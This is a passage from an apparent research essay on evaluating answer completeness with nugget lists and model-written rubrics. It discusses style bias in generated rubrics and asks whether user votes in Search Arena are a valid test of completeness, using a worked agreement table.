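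Other methods start from answers already marked as chosen or rejected. In *OpenRubrics* (2025) and *CDRRM* (2026), a model writes criteria that explain the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, and a filter keeps only the criteria that lead a judge to the original choice. These criteria are for training models and aren't limited to facts. Because the filter selects criteria that agree with the original choices, that agreement can't count as evidence that the criteria are good.

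Criteria written by a model can also reward style by mistake. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) kept the better answer short and made the worse one longer or added formatting to it. Judges using generated rubrics then generally picked the better answer less often. Comparing alternative answers while writing the rubric reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

Testing whether such nuggets predict readers' preferences requires several answers to the same question, so that researchers can write the nuggets from some comparisons and use them to predict the others. Search Arena has only two answers per question. The side-by-side comparisons from TREC 2026 would be more suitable because many systems answered the same topics.

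### Is preference a fair test of completeness?

An answer is meant to help the person who asked. A nugget list is a guess about what that person needs to know, and when a model writes the list, the guess needs an outside check. Users' preferences are a good check because, as Miroyan and colleagues point out, only users know the intent behind their questions. If users did not tend to prefer answers with more nuggets, it would be hard to argue that the lists contained what they wanted.

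The main objection is that people who ask a question usually don't know the answer. Someone who asks about a drug can't notice that an answer omits a dangerous interaction unless the other answer mentions it. If both answers omit it, the vote can't reveal the omission, but a good nugget list can. Miroyan and colleagues themselves don't treat the preferred answer as the correct one. Dietz adds that the criteria behind an overall impression are hidden, whereas people can inspect a nugget and argue about it.

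Completeness is also only one reason to prefer an answer, so even a perfect measure of it would often disagree with votes. Suppose completeness decides some share of the votes, and the rest are unrelated to it. The 69.5% agreement in Search Arena then fits very different situations:

| Votes decided by completeness | How often the score identifies the more complete answer | Agreement with votes |
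|---|---|---|
| 39% | 100% | 69.5% |
| 65% | 80% | 69.5% |
| 100% | 69.5% | 69.5% |

In the second row, for example, agreement is 0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.50. We can't tell from the votes alone whether the nugget scores are excellent and readers care about other things, or the scores are mediocre and readers care only about completeness.

Agreement can also overstate how much nuggets matter to readers. Users tend to prefer longer answers, and longer answers usually contain more nuggets, so some of the 69.5% agreement may come from length. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues didn't adjust for this. Miroyan and colleagues already have a statistical model of the votes that includes length and citations. Adding the difference in nugget scores to that model would show how much nugget scores predict beyond length and citations.

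Preferences can therefore show whether nugget scores predict which answers readers choose, but they are a poor test of whether the scores measure completeness. To test both, researchers could show people the same pairs of answers and ask which they prefer and, separately, which covers the question more fully. The people judging coverage should know the subject or have the sources, since otherwise they would miss the same omissions as ordinary users.
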